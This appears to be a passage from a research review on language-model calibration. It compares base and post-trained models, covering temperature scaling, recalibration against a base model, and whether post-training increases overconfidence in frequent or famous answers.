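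The difference probably comes from the tasks the models were given. In the MMLU experiment, a model only had to assign a probability to the next token, which is what base models are trained to do. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, an answer in a fixed format and an expression of uncertainty, and discarded responses in the wrong format. Base models are not trained to follow such instructions.

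The token-probability readouts also differ. Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning, so their figure reflects how predictable the wording is to the model as well as its confidence in the answer. The hedging scores also reflect more than confidence. A second model rated how uncertain each response sounded, and it tended to give high uncertainty ratings to responses that ignored the instructions. Many of these responses were wrong, which made some small models appear good at recognising their errors.

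A claim that base models are calibrated should specify how their confidence was measured. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B was badly overconfident on SimpleQA when Damani and colleagues asked it to state its confidence, but base models in the Qwen family were generally well calibrated on the same test when Nakkiran and colleagues sampled short answers after five examples. The evidence for calibration is good when confidence is measured by the probabilities of option letters or by agreement among short sampled answers, and poor when the models state their confidence.

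Post-trained models can be well calibrated on some tasks. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4, a post-trained model with 9 billion parameters, and found an ECE of 0.025 on common-sense questions and 0.016 on choosing the right ending for a passage. But its ECE was 0.315 on trivia answered from memory.

### Temperature scaling as a diagnosis

Temperature scaling applies the temperature formula from decoding to a model's confidence, using the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5, which, in a choice between two options, lowers confidence of 99% to 86%, 90% to 71%, and 60% to 54%.

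If a single temperature restores calibration, the model's probabilities had become too extreme but were still in a useful order. A temperature of 2.5 exactly reverses training that raises every probability to the power 2.5, the form of sharpening that a preference for typical text would produce. Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature on several tests, so their result is more informative than separate fits would have been. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning could distort confidence in ways that a temperature can't repair.

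Temperature scaling never changes which option is most probable on a question, but it can change which questions the model is most confident about. For example, if one question has two options at 50% each and another has one option at 60% and three at about 13% each, a temperature of 2 keeps the first question's top probability at 50% but lowers the second's from 60% to 41%.

Jin and colleagues later reported that a temperature fitted to one dataset often fails on others. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this variation by training a small component that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests and kept the performance gains from RLHF.

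Temperature scaling can also fail because of how confidence is measured. For ChatGPT on SciQ, Tian and colleagues found that scaling lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.084, but that of sampled confidence only from 0.256 to 0.180. When all ten samples agree, sampled confidence is exactly 1, which no temperature can lower, whereas scaling can still adjust a stated confidence of 95%.

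Some closed models give many of their answers the same raw confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. A more flexible correction brought GPT-4o's ECE to 4.8% or less on every benchmark. Such a correction can match the confidence of the answers scored 1.0 to their average accuracy, but it can't separate the correct ones from the wrong ones, because they all have the same raw score.

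Changing the temperature also has little effect on how confident a model's wording sounds. Zhou and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, and the models still used phrases that express certainty more often than phrases that express doubt. Rescaling can therefore correct the probabilities of an answer without making it sound less certain.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence without regard to the kind of question, which is its most serious limitation for studying frequency. Suppose a post-trained model is 90% confident in every answer, but is right on 90% of common facts and 50% of rare ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, lowering all confidence to 70% reduces the overall ECE to 0. But the model is now underconfident on common facts, where it was calibrated before, and still overconfident on rare ones. Good calibration on a mixed test after temperature scaling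 therefore doesn't rule out a distortion related to frequency.

### Using the base model to correct its successor

Temperature scaling usually requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo et al., 2025) introduces Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, which uses a base model's confidence instead. The method gives unlabelled questions to the base model and a post-trained model, then fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence into line with the base model's.

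It uses only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. When post-training corrects a base model's wrong answer, the base model's probabilities are a poor measure of how likely the new answer is to be right. Including such questions would push the temperature too high and make the post-trained model underconfident.

The method lowered ECE on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO. It also lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, with a base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference. The method seems to work because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. It can't be recovering GPT-4o's own earlier confidence, because Gemma is not GPT-4o's base model. Better-calibrated base models gave better results.

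According to *DiCal* (2026), post-training can shift confidence in two ways. It can make the final probabilities more extreme while leaving the model's intermediate processing much the same, or it can make the processing itself differ from the base model's. The paper's method again uses a base model to fit a single temperature without labels, but accounts for both kinds of change.

Both methods inherit the base model's mistakes. If the base model gives a famous but wrong name a probability of 40% and the post-trained model gives it 95%, the correction can bring confidence back towards 40%. If the base model was already overconfident in famous names, the correction will preserve that overconfidence.

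### Does post-training change the pull of frequent answers?

None of these before-and-after comparisons groups its questions or answers by popularity. As a result, almost no one has measured whether post-training strengthens or weakens models' tendency to favor frequent answers, even though its effect on overall calibration has received much attention.

The closest results are weak. Abdallah and colleagues found equal popularity correlations for Mistral and Zephyr, but the design of their test nearly guarantees that result. Xia and colleagues' mixed results for post-training don't use counts of how often any answer occurred.

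Sharpening alone would make frequent answers appear more often in samples, but it would not change which answer is most probable. Suppose a base model assigns 40% probability to a famous but incorrect director, 30% to the right one and 10% to each of three others. If post-training raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales them, the famous name rises to 63%, the right one stays at about 31%, and the others fall to 2% each. Users who sample answers will see the famous name more often, while those who get the most probable answer will see no difference, because the famous name already had the highest probability. A temperature of 2.5 would restore the original probabilities, including the famous name's original advantage.

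Training could also reorder the names, moving the correct one up or down, depending on what the raters or reward rules favour. Average confidence and ECE can't distinguish this reordering from sharpening that leaves the order unchanged.

Nakkiran and colleagues' tests provide some indirect evidence about rare facts. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA, so their confidence must have fallen roughly as far as their accuracy on the harder set. Suppose such a model has a confidence and accuracy of 80% on common facts and 20% on rare ones, and post-training raises its confidence to 95% on both without changing its accuracy. The model would then be overconfident by 15 points on common facts and 75 on rare ones. Post-training can thus worsen calibration most on rare facts without any change in the preference for famous names. However,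 SimpleQA is only a rough stand-in for rarity, because its questions were selected for difficulty.

Results from studies of only post-trained models fit this pattern. Xie and colleagues tested five models on trivia with and without a passage containing the answer. All five had a higher ECE when they had to answer from memory. For a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, ECE was 0.411 from memory and 0.244 with the passage. Tao and colleagues found that models gave more reliable confidence on subjects that mostly require reasoning, such as maths, than on those that mostly require knowledge, such as law and history. Training data frequency should matter most for recall, but accuracy was also lower on trivia from memory, which alone leaves more room for overconfidence.

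TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, measures frequent errors more directly. Tian and colleagues found that the ECE of sampled confidence was between 0.405 and 0.451 for all five assistants, compared with 0.074 to 0.151 on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses lowered the ECE to 0.198 for GPT-4 and 0.203 for ChatGPT, so these models could give some weight to an alternative when the prompt called for one. These figures can't show how much of the problem post-training added, because a base model that matches its training text should also be overconfident in common misconceptions, and four of the five assistants were closed models whose base versions the researchers couldn't test.

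Public information about current frontier models doesn't show how post-training affects their calibration. The releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked included no calibration results, and scores that penalise errors, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, don't show how the base model would have behaved.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on a fully open model family such as Olmo 3, whose developers released both the training text and models from successive stages of training. They could ask each version the same questions and count how often the answer changes to a name that is more frequent in the training text, and how often to a less frequent one. For questions where the answer stays the same, they could then fit a single temperature across all of them and check whether the remaining overconfidence is greater for frequent names.
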